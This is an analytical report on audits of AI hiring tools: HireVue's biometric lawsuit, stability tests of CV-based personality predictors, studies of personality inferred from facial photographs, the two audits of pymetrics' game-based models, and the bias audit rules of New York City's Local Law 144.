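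Critics also doubted the new inputs. Hickok called it a flawed assumption that intonation or word choice has a credible causal link with success at work. Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution told Wired that using AI to determine someone's ability is far-fetched, whether the software works from video, audio or text. His claim seems too broad for text, because structured interviews are among the better predictors of job performance and interviewers mainly score the content of the answers. It is unclear whether software can score that content as well as a trained person, or whether it transcribes the answers accurately, which is at issue in a 2025 complaint about speech recognition.

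HireVue commissioned a further audit that came closer to this question. In April 2021 the psychologist Richard Landers audited its video and game assessments to assess how far HireVue's methods of developing and maintaining them followed best practice in occupational psychology, the discipline that developed the usual standards for validating a hiring test (Landers 2021). The company still routinely has third parties audit its tools, according to its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025).

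### The Illinois lawsuit

In September 2019 Kristen Deyerler applied for a job at Varsity Tutors and interviewed through HireVue. In January 2022 she sued HireVue in Illinois on behalf of everyone in the state whose face it had scanned. Her complaint, *Deyerler v. HireVue Inc* (2022), relied on the state's Biometric Information Privacy Act. The act requires a company to explain in writing what it is collecting and why, and to obtain a written release, before it collects a scan of someone's face geometry. The company must also publish a schedule for deleting the data. Damages are $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. Deyerler alleged that HireVue had met none of these requirements, and cited the 29% figure as evidence that it scanned faces.

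The act regulates consent and storage, so a vendor could comply with it or break it regardless of whether its scores are accurate.

HireVue replied that it had collected no visual data in nine of the ten interviews at issue, according to Bloomberg Law's *HireVue Attempts to Escape Biometrics Suit Over AI Interviews* (2022). By then the case had six plaintiffs, and a former HireVue executive declared that only one of them had done an interview that used the scoring software. The executive's claim is plausible, because most customers bought only the video platform, and Kahn put the share using the predictive software at about 20%.

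In February 2024, the judge in *Deyerler v. HireVue, Inc* (2024), in the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois, let most of the case proceed. At that stage he had to disregard the executive's declaration in deciding whether the plaintiffs had a claim, and the act expressly lists face geometry. He also held that a separate Illinois law on AI video interviews did not displace the privacy act. HireVue defeated the claim that it had profited from biometric data because, as the law firm Epstein Becker Green explains, selling software is not the same as selling the data.

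HireVue had also argued that a scan is not a "biometric identifier" unless the company uses it to identify someone. The judge rejected this, but a federal appeals court in the western United States dismissed a claim against Meta because the face scan in that case could not identify the plaintiff. Ferrero (2025), in *Identifiable to Whom?*, treats that decision as part of a shift in defendants' favour in 2023 and 2024. If other courts follow the decision, software that analyses facial expressions without recognising people could fall outside the act.

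In November 2025 the judge refused to dismiss the applicants' revised complaint against HireVue. On January 20, 2026 the two sides jointly filed to end the case, according to Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026), and no court decided whether HireVue had broken the law.

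## Personality scores from CVs, profiles and photographs

Some hiring tools infer a candidate's personality from only a CV, an online profile or a photograph. Researchers who tested two commercial products found that they often gave the same person a different score the second time. Other researchers found that scores taken from photographs weakly predict people's careers, but this does not show whether the scores are related to personality.

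### The logic of a stability audit

In *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, Alene Rhea and colleagues examined Humantic AI and Crystal, which predict personality from the text of CVs and LinkedIn profiles. Humantic AI named Apple, PayPal and McKinsey as users, and Crystal claimed that 90% of Fortune 500 companies used its products. Neither vendor separated hiring from other uses such as sales. Both tools score people on DiSC, a test of dominance, influence, steadiness and conscientiousness, and Humantic AI also scores the Big Five traits. The company behind DiSC warns that its scores are "not recommended for pre-employment screening". Both vendors advertised accuracy of at least 80% but gave almost no detail on how they had measured it.

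The auditors could not see inside either model, so they tested the vendors' assumptions. Both tools let an employer rank a candidate scored from a CV against one scored from a LinkedIn profile, or compare scores made months apart. These comparisons make sense only if a score does not depend on the source, the file type or the date. Sloane and colleagues had likewise found that Humantic AI relied on the idea that personality is stable. The auditors gave each tool two versions of the same person's information and compared the scores, so they did not need to know anyone's true personality. If the scores disagreed, at least one was wrong, though matching scores could both be wrong.

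The participants were 94 graduate students in technical subjects at New York University, of whom 89 supplied CVs and 92 LinkedIn profiles. Between November 2020 and September 2021, the auditors varied the file format, the source, the date of scoring and whether the CV contained a LinkedIn link. They measured agreement between versions with a rank correlation, which is 1 when both versions put the candidates in the same order and near 0 when the orders are unrelated. They required at least 0.90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. They also checked whether one version gave higher scores overall, because a tool could rank candidates in the same order from both versions and still, for example, give higher scores to those scored from LinkedIn.

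### What happened to the scores

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlation among the traits that each tool scores.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the CV | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| CV or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | 0.18 to 0.71 |
| LinkedIn link added to the CV | Not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| Same CV scored a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
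| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The file-format results don't allow a fair comparison of the two products, because the auditors tested PDF against plain text for Crystal and PDF against Word for Humantic AI. Still, Crystal's scores could change a lot even when the wording was the same. Two people's steadiness scores were around 30 from plain text and around 60 from a PDF, while two others scored higher from plain text.

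Changing the source had a much larger effect. Crystal's lowest correlation between CV and LinkedIn scores was 0.23, for dominance. If the scores follow a bell curve, CVs and LinkedIn profiles would rank two candidates in the same order on dominance only about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The auditors scored both sources on the same day, so the passage of time does not explain the difference.

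Humantic AI's figures for the same comparison are too high because the tool took information from LinkedIn when it found a link, and 57 of the 84 CVs referred to LinkedIn. Among the 27 people whose CVs did not, the correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.30. When a document contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, the tool also permanently associated the two and returned the same personality for any later document with that address, even one that was otherwise blank. In one case, it associated a participant's LinkedIn profile with the email address of someone the participant had listed as a reference.

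Some of the evidence is weaker because people may have edited their LinkedIn profiles over the months, and because the auditors scored the CVs with and without links about four months apart. Students on similar courses may also have similar personalities, which would make them harder to rank and lower the correlations. But employers choose among similar applicants too, which is partly why Rhea and colleagues recruited this group. Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week and offered to collaborate. The auditors refused so that they could stay independent, and they could not rule out that the company changed its tool in response to the audit. Either product may have changed since 2021.

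A vendor could object that scores should differ because a CV and a LinkedIn profile contain different text. An employer could avoid the inconsistency by using only one source, but would still not know which source, if either, reveals personality. The auditors did not examine hiring outcomes, so their results do not show whether the tools disadvantaged any group. An unstable tool could pass a bias audit, just as random selection could.

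### Personality from a single photograph

In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) estimated the Big Five traits of 96,909 people from their LinkedIn photographs and compared the scores with their careers. All had graduated from leading US business schools between 2000 and 2023. The initial sample had 235,930 graduates, but many had no photograph that the software could use, and others had taken their first job abroad.

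Kachur, Osin and colleagues, some of whom worked for technology companies, developed the software and described it in *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020). They collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 Russian-speaking volunteers, mostly white, who also filled in a personality questionnaire. One neural network reduced each face to 128 numbers, and another was trained to predict the questionnaire scores from those numbers. For people not included in the training data, the predictions correlated with the questionnaire scores at between 0.14 and 0.36, depending on the trait and the person's sex. On average, the software correctly identified which of two people scored higher on a trait 58% of the time. Guenzel and colleagues used a later version, trained on a larger sample.

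For each outcome, the researchers found the combination of the five scores that best predicted it. They then compared the fifth of graduates whose combined scores were most favourable with the fifth whose combined scores were least favourable.

| Gap between the top and bottom fifths | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| First pay, adjusted for graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| First pay, also adjusted for race, age, photo features and school | 4.3% | 4.7% |
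| First pay, also adjusted for occupation | 2.8% | 4.2% |
| Growth in pay over five years | 2.2% | 2.4% |
| Rank of business school | 2.6 places | 6.6 places |
| Time in first job | 20% | 37% |

For comparison, the gap in first pay between Black and white graduates was 3.5% for men and 7.3% for women, with the same adjustments as in the table's second row. The scores also predicted seniority in the first job.

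These averages are of little use for judging individuals. Of two graduates of the same sex, the one with the more favourable face score would earn more about 52% of the time, by a rough calculation from the spread of pay. The pay figures are estimates that a data company, Revelio Labs, calculated from each person's job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. The scores may therefore predict who gets well-paid kinds of jobs, but the study has no data on how well anyone did the work.

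Guenzel and colleagues write in a draft that their research "should not [be] viewed, as advocacy" for using personality scores from photographs in hiring, and they call the practice statistical discrimination "in its most fundamental form". But the draft's abstract describes the scores as suitable for wide adoption in "hiring processes". The abstract of their 2026 version drops that phrase and describes the growing use of such scores in screening as an ethical concern. It also reports that people tend to enter occupations that value the traits in their photo scores, and earn more when their traits match their occupation.

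Gizmodo compared the study to phrenology, the practice of judging character from the shape of the skull. *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the paper impressive but conceded that machine learning makes it hard to say in simple terms what the five traits are.

### The charge of physiognomy

Scholars including Luke Stark and Jevan Hutson criticise such software as "physiognomic AI", a revival of physiognomy. Part of the objection is to how physiognomy was used in the past. In the late 1800s, for example, officials encouraged British teachers to pick out "feeble-minded" children by whether they looked "stupid or bright", as *Intuitive Thinking is Associated with Stronger Belief in Physiognomy* recounts. As with ability tests, this history is a reason to be suspicious of the scores, but it does not show whether they are valid.

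Andrews, Smart and Birhane (2024), in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions*, also make an argument about evidence, and name Kachur and colleagues' software as one of their targets. They accept that the software finds real patterns, but argue that accurate predictions don't show what those patterns mean. They are responding to defenders of such software, who say that if it predicts people's traits accurately, there must be something real in the link between faces and character.

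One of their examples is a program that sorted faces into "normal", "drug addicted", "autistic" and "criminal" with 89.5% accuracy. Its developers gathered the pictures from the web, probably by searching for those words. The sample pictures labelled autistic all showed people with chromosomal disorders, and a search for criminals returns mostly mugshots. The program could have reached that accuracy by recognising chromosomal disorders and mugshots, without detecting autism or criminality.

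Kachur and colleagues were more careful. They asked volunteers for neutral expressions and no make-up, screened the pictures, and tested the software on new people. But they acknowledge they cannot separate the shape of a face from lighting, angle, remaining make-up and the choice of picture. They also describe earlier findings on faces and personality as inconsistent and hard to replicate. For conscientiousness, the earlier correlations they list range from −0.06 to 0.63.

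### What the photograph scores might be picking up

The link between photograph scores and pay could come from personality, from other characteristics such as race or wealth, from how people react to a face, or from chance.

Chance cannot explain the main result, a pay gap between the top and bottom fifths of 4.3% for men and 4.7% for women. Guenzel and colleagues chose the combination of scores that best fitted pay, so even random scores would produce some gap, but with this many graduates it would be only about 1% for men and 2% for women. The results from smaller samples are less convincing. Among 217 women from top schools, the gap was about 16%, but none of the five scores reliably predicted pay, and random scores would produce a gap of about that size. The 2.4% gap in women's pay growth is also about what chance would produce. Researchers could avoid this problem by using half of the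 graduates to choose the combination and the other half to measure the gap.

Some evidence suggests that the scores do measure personality. Graduates whose faces the software rates as conscientious went to better schools, as questionnaire research would predict. The size of the effect is also plausible. If a photo score correlates at 0.35 with conscientiousness, and conscientiousness correlates at 0.20 with success at work, the photo score would correlate with success at about 0.07, which is roughly the size of the raw link with pay.

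But the photo scores do not correlate with one another as questionnaire scores do. Among the men who took Kachur and colleagues' questionnaire, those who were more agreeable also tended to be more conscientious (a correlation of 0.41). Among the male business graduates, the correlation between photo scores for the same two traits was −0.30. MBA graduates are an unusual group, but it is hard to see why the more agreeable among them would be less conscientious.

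Guenzel and colleagues also compared two photographs of each of 273 people, taken eight years apart on average. When two people's scores from the older photographs differed by one point, their scores from the newer ones differed by 0.57 to 0.69 points on average. They take this as evidence that the method is consistent. The result is respectable, but it does not show that the scores measure personality, because faces keep much of their shape over time whether or not that shape is related to personality.

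The graduates never took a personality test, as Knowledge at Wharton points out. Researchers could check the software directly by giving them one and asking colleagues to rate their personalities. If the software measures conscientiousness, its conscientiousness score should match the test and ratings for that trait better than its other four scores do. The score's link with pay should also largely disappear once researchers account for the test results and ratings. If the link remained, something other than measured personality would have to explain it.

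The software might be detecting race, age, grooming or wealth instead of personality. Guenzel and colleagues analysed men and women separately, so sex cannot explain the gaps. They also adjusted for race, age, attractiveness, glasses, facial expression and the quality of the photograph. Among men, adjusting for attractiveness and the features of the photograph cut the pay gap from 10.9% to 4.6%. Part of the gap this removed could still reflect personality, since outgoing people may smile more in photographs.

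The adjustments are also incomplete. Guenzel and colleagues inferred race from names and faces, and checked the method against some students' own answers. The correlations ranged from 0.51 for Hispanic students to 0.77 for Black students, so some racial differences in pay could remain in the results. They did not adjust for family wealth, which can pay for straighter teeth and a professional photographer. Researchers could test whether these factors explain the results by asking people about their race and family income, and by photographing everyone again in the same clothes and lighting. They could also compare siblings, who share much of their family background. If the scores were then no longer linked to pay, they were probably proxies for race or family background.

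Recruiters and managers may also favour some faces. Among men, a one-standard-deviation increase in attractiveness was associated with 1.4% higher first pay, even after the other adjustments. A correspondence study could test for favouritism by sending employers identical CVs with photographs altered to raise or lower the software's score. Because the applicants would be fictitious, employers could not be detecting their personalities, so a preference for the high-scoring faces would show that favouritism explains at least part of the link.

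Researchers could also look at work that people judge without seeing who did it, such as anonymously marked exams. Guenzel and colleagues found only weak correlations between photo scores and grades or admission test results, averaging 0.06 for men and 0.09 for women. Favouritism would produce this pattern, but so could a weak measure of personality. Both explanations can also be true. Guenzel and colleagues cite research suggesting that people expect those with babyish faces to be warm and submissive, and that being treated that way can make them more agreeable.

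### Whether an employer needs to know the cause

An employer might say that none of this matters as long as the score identifies better workers. This reply has some merit, because criterion validity requires evidence that a score predicts performance, not an explanation of why it does. Guenzel and colleagues add that a business school's rank also explains little of the variation in pay, yet employers use it.

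However, the photograph study does not provide that evidence, because it predicts estimated pay rather than performance. If recruiters favour certain faces, an employer who hired by the score would favour the same faces, and later career data would make the score appear to work.

Even good evidence that a score predicts performance would not show that it measures the trait in its name. If people with a certain kind of face performed slightly better on average, an employer could use that to make slightly better hiring decisions. But concluding that a particular applicant was careless because the software gave them a low conscientiousness score would still be a specious inference unless the vendor had separately shown that the score measures conscientiousness.

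Guenzel and colleagues raise an objection that would apply even if the scores were valid. They point out that a vendor can program a tool to produce equal outcomes across races and sexes, but the tool could still reject some white men because their faces predict less desirable personalities than other white men's do. Applicants cannot easily change their faces, and someone who had worked to become more conscientious might get no credit for it. A bias audit of such a tool could report an impact ratio of 1 for every group.

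## Pymetrics, audited twice

Pymetrics, a New York company, screened job applicants by how they played short computer games. In 2020, academic researchers from a university that the company paid confirmed that its software tested models against the four-fifths rule before release. In 2026, a second academic team reported that the models for many individual jobs had fallen short of the rule with real applicants. Both findings can be true because the company ran its test on a reference group of past players, while the second team studied the people who applied for each job.

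### From games to a recommendation

Pymetrics adapted its games from psychology experiments and used them to estimate traits such as willingness to take risks, processing speed, trust, altruism and planning ability. Applicants played 12 or 16 games, 12 of which were the same for every job. The games could not be won or lost, and the software recorded how each person played. In the version the first team examined, it reduced this record to 64 numbers, called features.

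To build a model for a job, pymetrics had at least 50 of the employer's current workers in that role, usually its best performers, play the games. It compared their play with that of a sample of past players, using a method that looks for the boundary best separating the two groups. Each applicant then received a score from 0 to 1 for how closely their play resembled the workers'. A score above 0.5 counted as "recommend" and a lower one as "do not recommend", although some employers saw finer grades. The average position drew about 2,400 applications and the models recommended 58% of applicants, so an employer was unlikely to look at those who weren't recommended.

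The product rests on the assumption that game results predict job success, according to the matrix in which Sloane and colleagues traced it to eugenics. But a model of this kind learns any difference between an employer's workers and other players. If a bank's 50 best analysts are mostly young men who play a lot of video games, quick reactions may raise an applicant's score whether or not analysts need them.

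Pymetrics tried to correct for this before releasing a model. It ran the model on a "bias group", typically more than 10,000 past players who had stated their race and sex, with equal numbers from each demographic group. The software searched for a set of features that predicted well and kept every impact ratio at 0.8 or above. For example, if a model using all 64 features had a ratio of 0.7 for women, and dropping three features raised it to 0.85 with little loss of accuracy, Pymetrics would release the second version. If no version passed, it could ask the employer to choose its example workers differently, or release nothing.

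### What the first team checked

In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues tested whether this procedure worked as pymetrics described it (*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, 2021). They read the source code and seven completed "notebooks", the files in which the company's data scientists build a model and record their steps. Pymetrics had picked five of the notebooks at random from recent projects. The sixth came from a client that had asked for extensive changes to the adverse impact test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

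The auditors found that the code calculated impact ratios correctly for men and women and for five racial and ethnic groups. The models did not use race, sex or obvious proxies such as postcodes as inputs. The auditors also tried to trick the software into approving a biased model by manipulating the data on an employer's workers. Each time, the software either found a version that met the four-fifths rule or failed the model.

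A data scientist could still skip the test and upload the model, because nothing in the code prevented it. Pymetrics relied instead on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist. The auditors considered this reasonable protection against carelessness and noted that deliberate abuse would take two people.

Last, the auditors checked how pymetrics handled missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Gaps were more common in some groups than in others, so this could have distorted the bias test. The auditors tried several other ways of filling the gaps, and the model still met the four-fifths rule unless the employer accepted fewer than about a fifth of players.

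Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had "passed the audit", subject to the limits they had agreed to. They had promised not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule or to examine combined groups, such as Black women. They also did not check pymetrics' yearly tests of released models on real applicants.

The auditors also did not examine whether the games measured the intended abilities, or whether those abilities mattered for the job. As computer scientists, they considered this beyond their capabilities. Sloane and colleagues wanted to fill this kind of gap by putting psychologists on audit teams. Pymetrics did show the auditors a confidential presentation of its validation studies, and the auditors urged the company to publish the results.

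### Who paid and who set the questions

Pymetrics agreed to pay $104,465 for the audit under a contract that Northeastern University, where Wilson works, published. The contract defined fairness in advance. Every model that pymetrics considered ready had to have an impact ratio of at least 0.8 by sex and race, and the company had to withhold any model it could not bring up to that level.

In *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, Young, Katell and Krafft (2022) objected that pymetrics had funded the audit and set its scope, and that four of the audit paper's eight authors, including the company's chief executive, worked for pymetrics. Wilson also sat on the executive committee of the conference that accepted the paper. Young and colleagues doubted that the team would have submitted the paper if the results had contradicted the company's claims. Pymetrics later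 advertised its product as "independently audited".

Wilson and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism in their 2021 paper. They argued that if only unpaid audits counted as objective, few people could afford to do them, and graduate students would end up working for nothing. They took the money as a grant to the university, paid in full before they delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret from pymetrics, and say that its employees contributed to the paper's background, design and discussion but did not alter the audit's methods or results. The contract let pymetrics review a draft for 30 days, remove proprietary information and have any repairs mentioned, but not edit the findings. The team also published its budget and a lightly redacted final report, according to Northeastern University's *Algorithm Audits*.

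Brookings judged the audit much more thorough than ORCAA's audit of HireVue, but noted that it did not disclose bias statistics for finished models. There is no sign that the payment changed the results. The objection about scope has proved stronger, because the second team found disparities among real applicants, whom the first team had not examined.

### How pooling hides a disparity

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records that pymetrics supplied of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people, made between December 2018 and December 2022 for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. The company could remove confidential information from the paper, but could not edit or veto the research.

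When the researchers pooled all the applications, the results looked acceptable. The models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Pymetrics' own researchers had published a similar analysis. So had an outside firm in BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023), which reported a ratio of 0.915 for Black applicants in 2022 and gave the product an overall "pass". That audit, for New York City's bias audit law, used pooled data, as the city allows. (Its tables also disagree with each other. One lists 197,821 men, while the groups of men in another add up to 237,416.)

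Pooling can hide a disparity completely. In this hypothetical case, 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for each of two jobs.

| | Black applicants advanced | White applicants advanced | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 80 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Job 2 | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs pooled | 120 of 200 | 120 of 200 | 1.00 |

Job 1 fails the four-fifths rule against white applicants and job 2 fails it against Black applicants, but the two groups' selection rates are equal when the jobs are pooled. The first employer's preference for Black applicants does not help a Black applicant who wants job 2.

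Pooling data across jobs can also create a disparity that doesn't exist in any individual job. Suppose 80% of applicants from each group advance for job 1 and 40% for job 2. If 150 of 200 white applicants choose job 1 and 150 of 200 Black applicants choose job 2, the pooled rates are 70% and 50%, a ratio of 0.71, even though both groups advance at the same rate within each job. An employer could reasonably object to that figure. US guidelines apply the rule job by job, and Bommasani and colleagues call relying only on pooled data an "improper, or at minimum an incomplete" reading of them.

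### Testing each position

A position counted as showing adverse impact only if it met two conditions. The group's impact ratio had to be below 0.8, and the gap had to be too large to put down to luck. The researchers checked the second condition with a z-test, which expresses the gap between two selection rates in standard errors:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √[p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. In job 2 above, the gap is 0.2 and p is 0.5, so the standard error is 0.071 and z is 2.8. This exceeds 1.96, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level.

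Testing hundreds of positions can also produce false positives. The researchers required at least 30 applicants who had stated their race, which left 772 positions they could test for adverse impact against Black applicants. Even if every model treated the groups alike, about 39 of 772 simple comparisons would show a statistically significant difference at the 5% level by chance, in one direction or the other.

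They dealt with this using the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the positive results to 5%. It ranks the results by the probability of getting such a gap by luck, from lowest to highest, and applies stricter thresholds nearer the top of the list. With 772 tests, that probability has to be below about 0.00006 for the first result (0.05 / 772) and below about 0.005 for the 80th (80 × 0.05 / 772). The method finds the lowest-ranked result that meets its threshold and accepts it and everything above it.

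| | Asian | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled selection rate | 53.3% | 52.5% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Positions tested | 883 | 772 | 748 | 877 |
| Adverse impact before correction | 8.5% | 17.6% | 6.1% | 1.9% |
| Adverse impact after correction | 5.3% | 10.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Group's applications that went to those positions | 14.7% | 25.9% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Group's applicants who applied to at least one | 18.5% | 30.7% | 2.0% | 1.1% |

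The correction leaves some error because the four-fifths rule compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and that group often did best partly by chance. But chance would affect every group, so it can't easily explain why 82 positions showed adverse impact against Black applicants and only four against white applicants.

The last two rows of the table are easy to confuse. The text of *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) correctly gives 25.87% as a share of applications, as does HR Dive, but Lichtenberg's headline refers to "over 25% of Black applicants". Neither figure is a count of people whom a model wrongly rejected, since many applicants to these positions received a recommendation.

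In the 82 positions, Black applicants submitted 39,986 applications and would have received 11,513 more recommendations if the models had recommended them at the same rate as the most successful group. That is an average gap of about 29 percentage points. Spread over all applications from Black applicants, the same shortfall is about 7 points. The pooled figures could therefore look harmless mostly because positions with small gaps diluted the disparities, rather than because positions that favoured Black applicants cancelled them, as in the two-job example.

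Even pooling by type of job hid most of the problem. Management positions together had a ratio of 0.87 for Black applicants, but about 15% of those positions showed adverse impact.

The researchers also looked at the combined race and gender groups that the first team had agreed to leave out. About 44% of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact against Black women, compared with 35% for Black men. Both figures are higher than the figure for Black applicants as a whole, partly because each group is compared with the most successful of a larger number of groups.

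Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) that the amount of bias had surprised her. The vendor had published audits of its pooled results, and she had expected its algorithms to be an example of best practice.

### How neutral games produced unequal results

The games contain no names, faces, schools or addresses, so the source of the disparities is less obvious than in a CV screener that penalises the word "women's". One possible source is that groups play differently. In the data Wilson and colleagues examined for the first audit, men and women differed significantly on 19 of the 64 features by one statistical test and on 30 by another, and racial groups also differed on many features. With thousands of players, even a slight difference can be statistically significant, but slight differences can add up. If an employer's best workers share a style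 of play that is more common in one group, the model will favour that group.

Pymetrics' adjustment should have prevented this, but it probably failed for some positions because the reference group did not resemble the applicants. Suppose a bank's model recommends 55% of white players and 50% of Black players in the reference group, a ratio of 0.91. The bank then recruits mainly through a few finance courses, whose white students play the games much like its current analysts do. If the same model recommends 70% of the white applicants and 50% of the Black applicants, the ratio falls to 0.71.

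Wilson and colleagues had warned of this possibility. The reference group was made up of applicants to earlier clients who had chosen to state their race and sex, and the auditors could not tell whether this group resembled future applicants. They were reassured by pymetrics' statement that it retested models on real applicants every year and replaced any that failed, but they did not audit this retesting. Bommasani and colleagues do not report how often pymetrics replaced a model, so some of the 82 positions may have had a failing model that the company later withdrew.

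The disparities do not prove that the features were mere proxies for race. A fair test would also produce a gap if it measured planning ability well, the job required planning, and one group of applicants planned better on average. Telling the two cases apart requires checking whether the scores predict job performance, which the second team did not do either.

### One vendor, many rejections

Pymetrics kept an applicant's game results for 330 days and reused them whenever that person applied to another of its clients. Someone who applied to two companies, expecting two separate chances, might therefore get the same assessment twice. In 42 cases, different companies also shared a model.

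Among people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation. If each position had independently rejected the average 42% of applicants, the figure would have been about 3%. Among those who applied to ten, 4% were rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues call rejection from every position "systemic rejection". They also ran 939 applicants through 495 models and found that every applicant would have passed at least 52. But applicants would have needed to try about 25 positions to reduce the risk of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

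A perfectly accurate test would reject the same weak candidates repeatedly, and a lottery would spread its rejections evenly, so repeated rejection alone is not evidence of a bad tool. The researchers contrast pymetrics with a correspondence study of 108 large US employers, whose rejections were close to independent. However, that study used invented CVs designed to be equally appealing, so employers had few differences in quality to agree on. The stronger concern is that a shared tool that misjudges someone can repeat the mistake at every company that uses it. Most applicants were less exposed to this risk, since 84% applied to only one position in the data.

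### What the second study leaves open

Only about 40% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they undercounted adverse impact as a result, because they had to leave out positions with too few answers and could not count affected applicants who didn't state their race. The rates could also be wrong in either direction if people who state their race play the games differently from those who don't. The data are international, with London as the most common city, so the US law that the four-fifths rule is used to enforce may not cover some of these positions.

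The researchers did not know whom the employers finally hired, or whom they would have chosen without the software. The summary in Stanford HAI's *AI hiring tools can yield racial bias and systemic rejection* therefore goes too far in claiming that these tools "increase racial bias". The study shows that the models' recommendations were unequal, but human recruiters' choices might have been either more unequal or less. Harver, which now owns pymetrics, did not respond to Lichtenberg's request for comment.

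The team also could not test whether pymetrics could have used a less discriminatory model that served the employer equally well, which matters in a disparate-impact case. This is testable in principle because the company's software already searches many sets of features for each job. An auditor could repeat that search for the 82 positions, using the real applicants in place of the reference group, and measure how much accuracy a fairer version would lose. The auditor would need the model-building files that the first team had, the applicant records that the second team had, and job performance data for the people hired.

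## New York City's bias audit law

New York City requires the type of audit that gave pymetrics a "pass" on its pooled results. Under the city's Local Law 144, an employer may not use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has calculated their impact ratios within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The City Council passed the law in November 2021, and enforcement began on July 5, 2023. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) describes New York as the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. The law does not require an employer to stop using a tool, however low the ratios are.

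### Which tools count

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, classification or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined "substantially" in final rules adopted in April 2023. A tool meets this definition if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's judgement.

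This wording seems to exempt some tools that count for more of a decision than tools it covers. Suppose one employer gives a tool's score 30% of the weight and divides the rest among three other criteria, none of which counts for more than 25%. The law covers that tool. If a second employer gives the score and an interview 50% each, the tool seems to be exempt because the score does not outweigh the interview. The rules also don't explain how to measure weight. If an employer gives experience 60% and the score 40%, but nearly all the applicants have similar experience, the score will largely determine the ranking even though the tool is exempt.

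Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 17 experts and practitioners who worked with the law. They conclude that industry lobbying narrowed the definition until most companies considered their tools exempt. The city's September 2022 draft, for example, covered scores that employers used to "overrule or modify" other conclusions, while the final version covers only "overrule". A recruiter who moves a candidate from third place to ninth after seeing a low score has modified a judgement, but perhaps not overruled it. Other changes broadened the definition. For example, the department dropped a condition that would have exempted some carelessly built tools by covering only models that developers had refined with cross-validation or separate test data.

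The definition still requires a computer to choose at least some of the inputs and their weights. As Groves and colleagues point out, this exempts a program whose developer set discriminatory weights by hand. Software that only transcribes an interview is exempt too. According to DCWP's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law also exempts tools that search CV banks or invite people to apply, because it protects only people who have applied for a specific job. An outreach tool that contacted twice as many men as women would need no audit.

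The law makes employers, not vendors, responsible for the audit, mainly because few vendors are based in the city. So if two employers use the same product in different ways, only one of them may need an audit.

### The two calculations

For a tool that selects applicants or sorts them into classes, the auditor calculates the selection rate and impact ratio for each sex, for seven racial and ethnic groups, and for the 14 combinations of the two. The categories come from a form on which US employers report the makeup of their workforce to the federal government. The city did not include age or disability.

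Combinations of sex and race can reveal gaps that don't appear in the broader groups. In the City of New York's worked example, a CV-screening tool has a ratio of 0.98 for women and at least 0.84 for every racial group, but 0.79 for Native American women. However, the last ratio is based on only 17 women, and the tool selected seven of them. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90.

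To deal with this problem, the rules let an auditor omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. Native American women are 0.7% of the applicants in the example, so the auditor could omit their ratio, the only one below 0.8. The summary would still have to include the auditor's justification and the group's size and selection rate, so a reader could calculate the ratio.

A group's percentage of the data is a poor guide to whether the group is large enough to give a reliable ratio. In another of the city's examples, with 168 applicants, the four Pacific Islander men make up 2.4% of the data, so the auditor has to report a ratio for them. In a pool of 100,000 applicants, the auditor could omit the ratio for a group of 1,900 people (1.9%), which is more than enough for a reliable result.

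For a tool that gives scores, the auditor uses a scoring rate instead of a selection rate. The scoring rate is the share of a group that scores above the median for all applicants. The city's example is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". In it, 75% of Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 35% of white men and 25% of Asian women. The ratios to the rate for Hispanic men are 0.47 for white men and 0.33 for Asian women, although the groups are again small.

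The first draft of the rules compared average scores instead, which makes the ratio depend on where the scale starts. Using the median removes this dependence. In the draft's version of the example, Hispanic women averaged 47 points and the highest-scoring groups 86, a ratio of 0.55. If the vendor added 100 points to every score, no applicant's rank would change, but the ratio would rise to 0.79.

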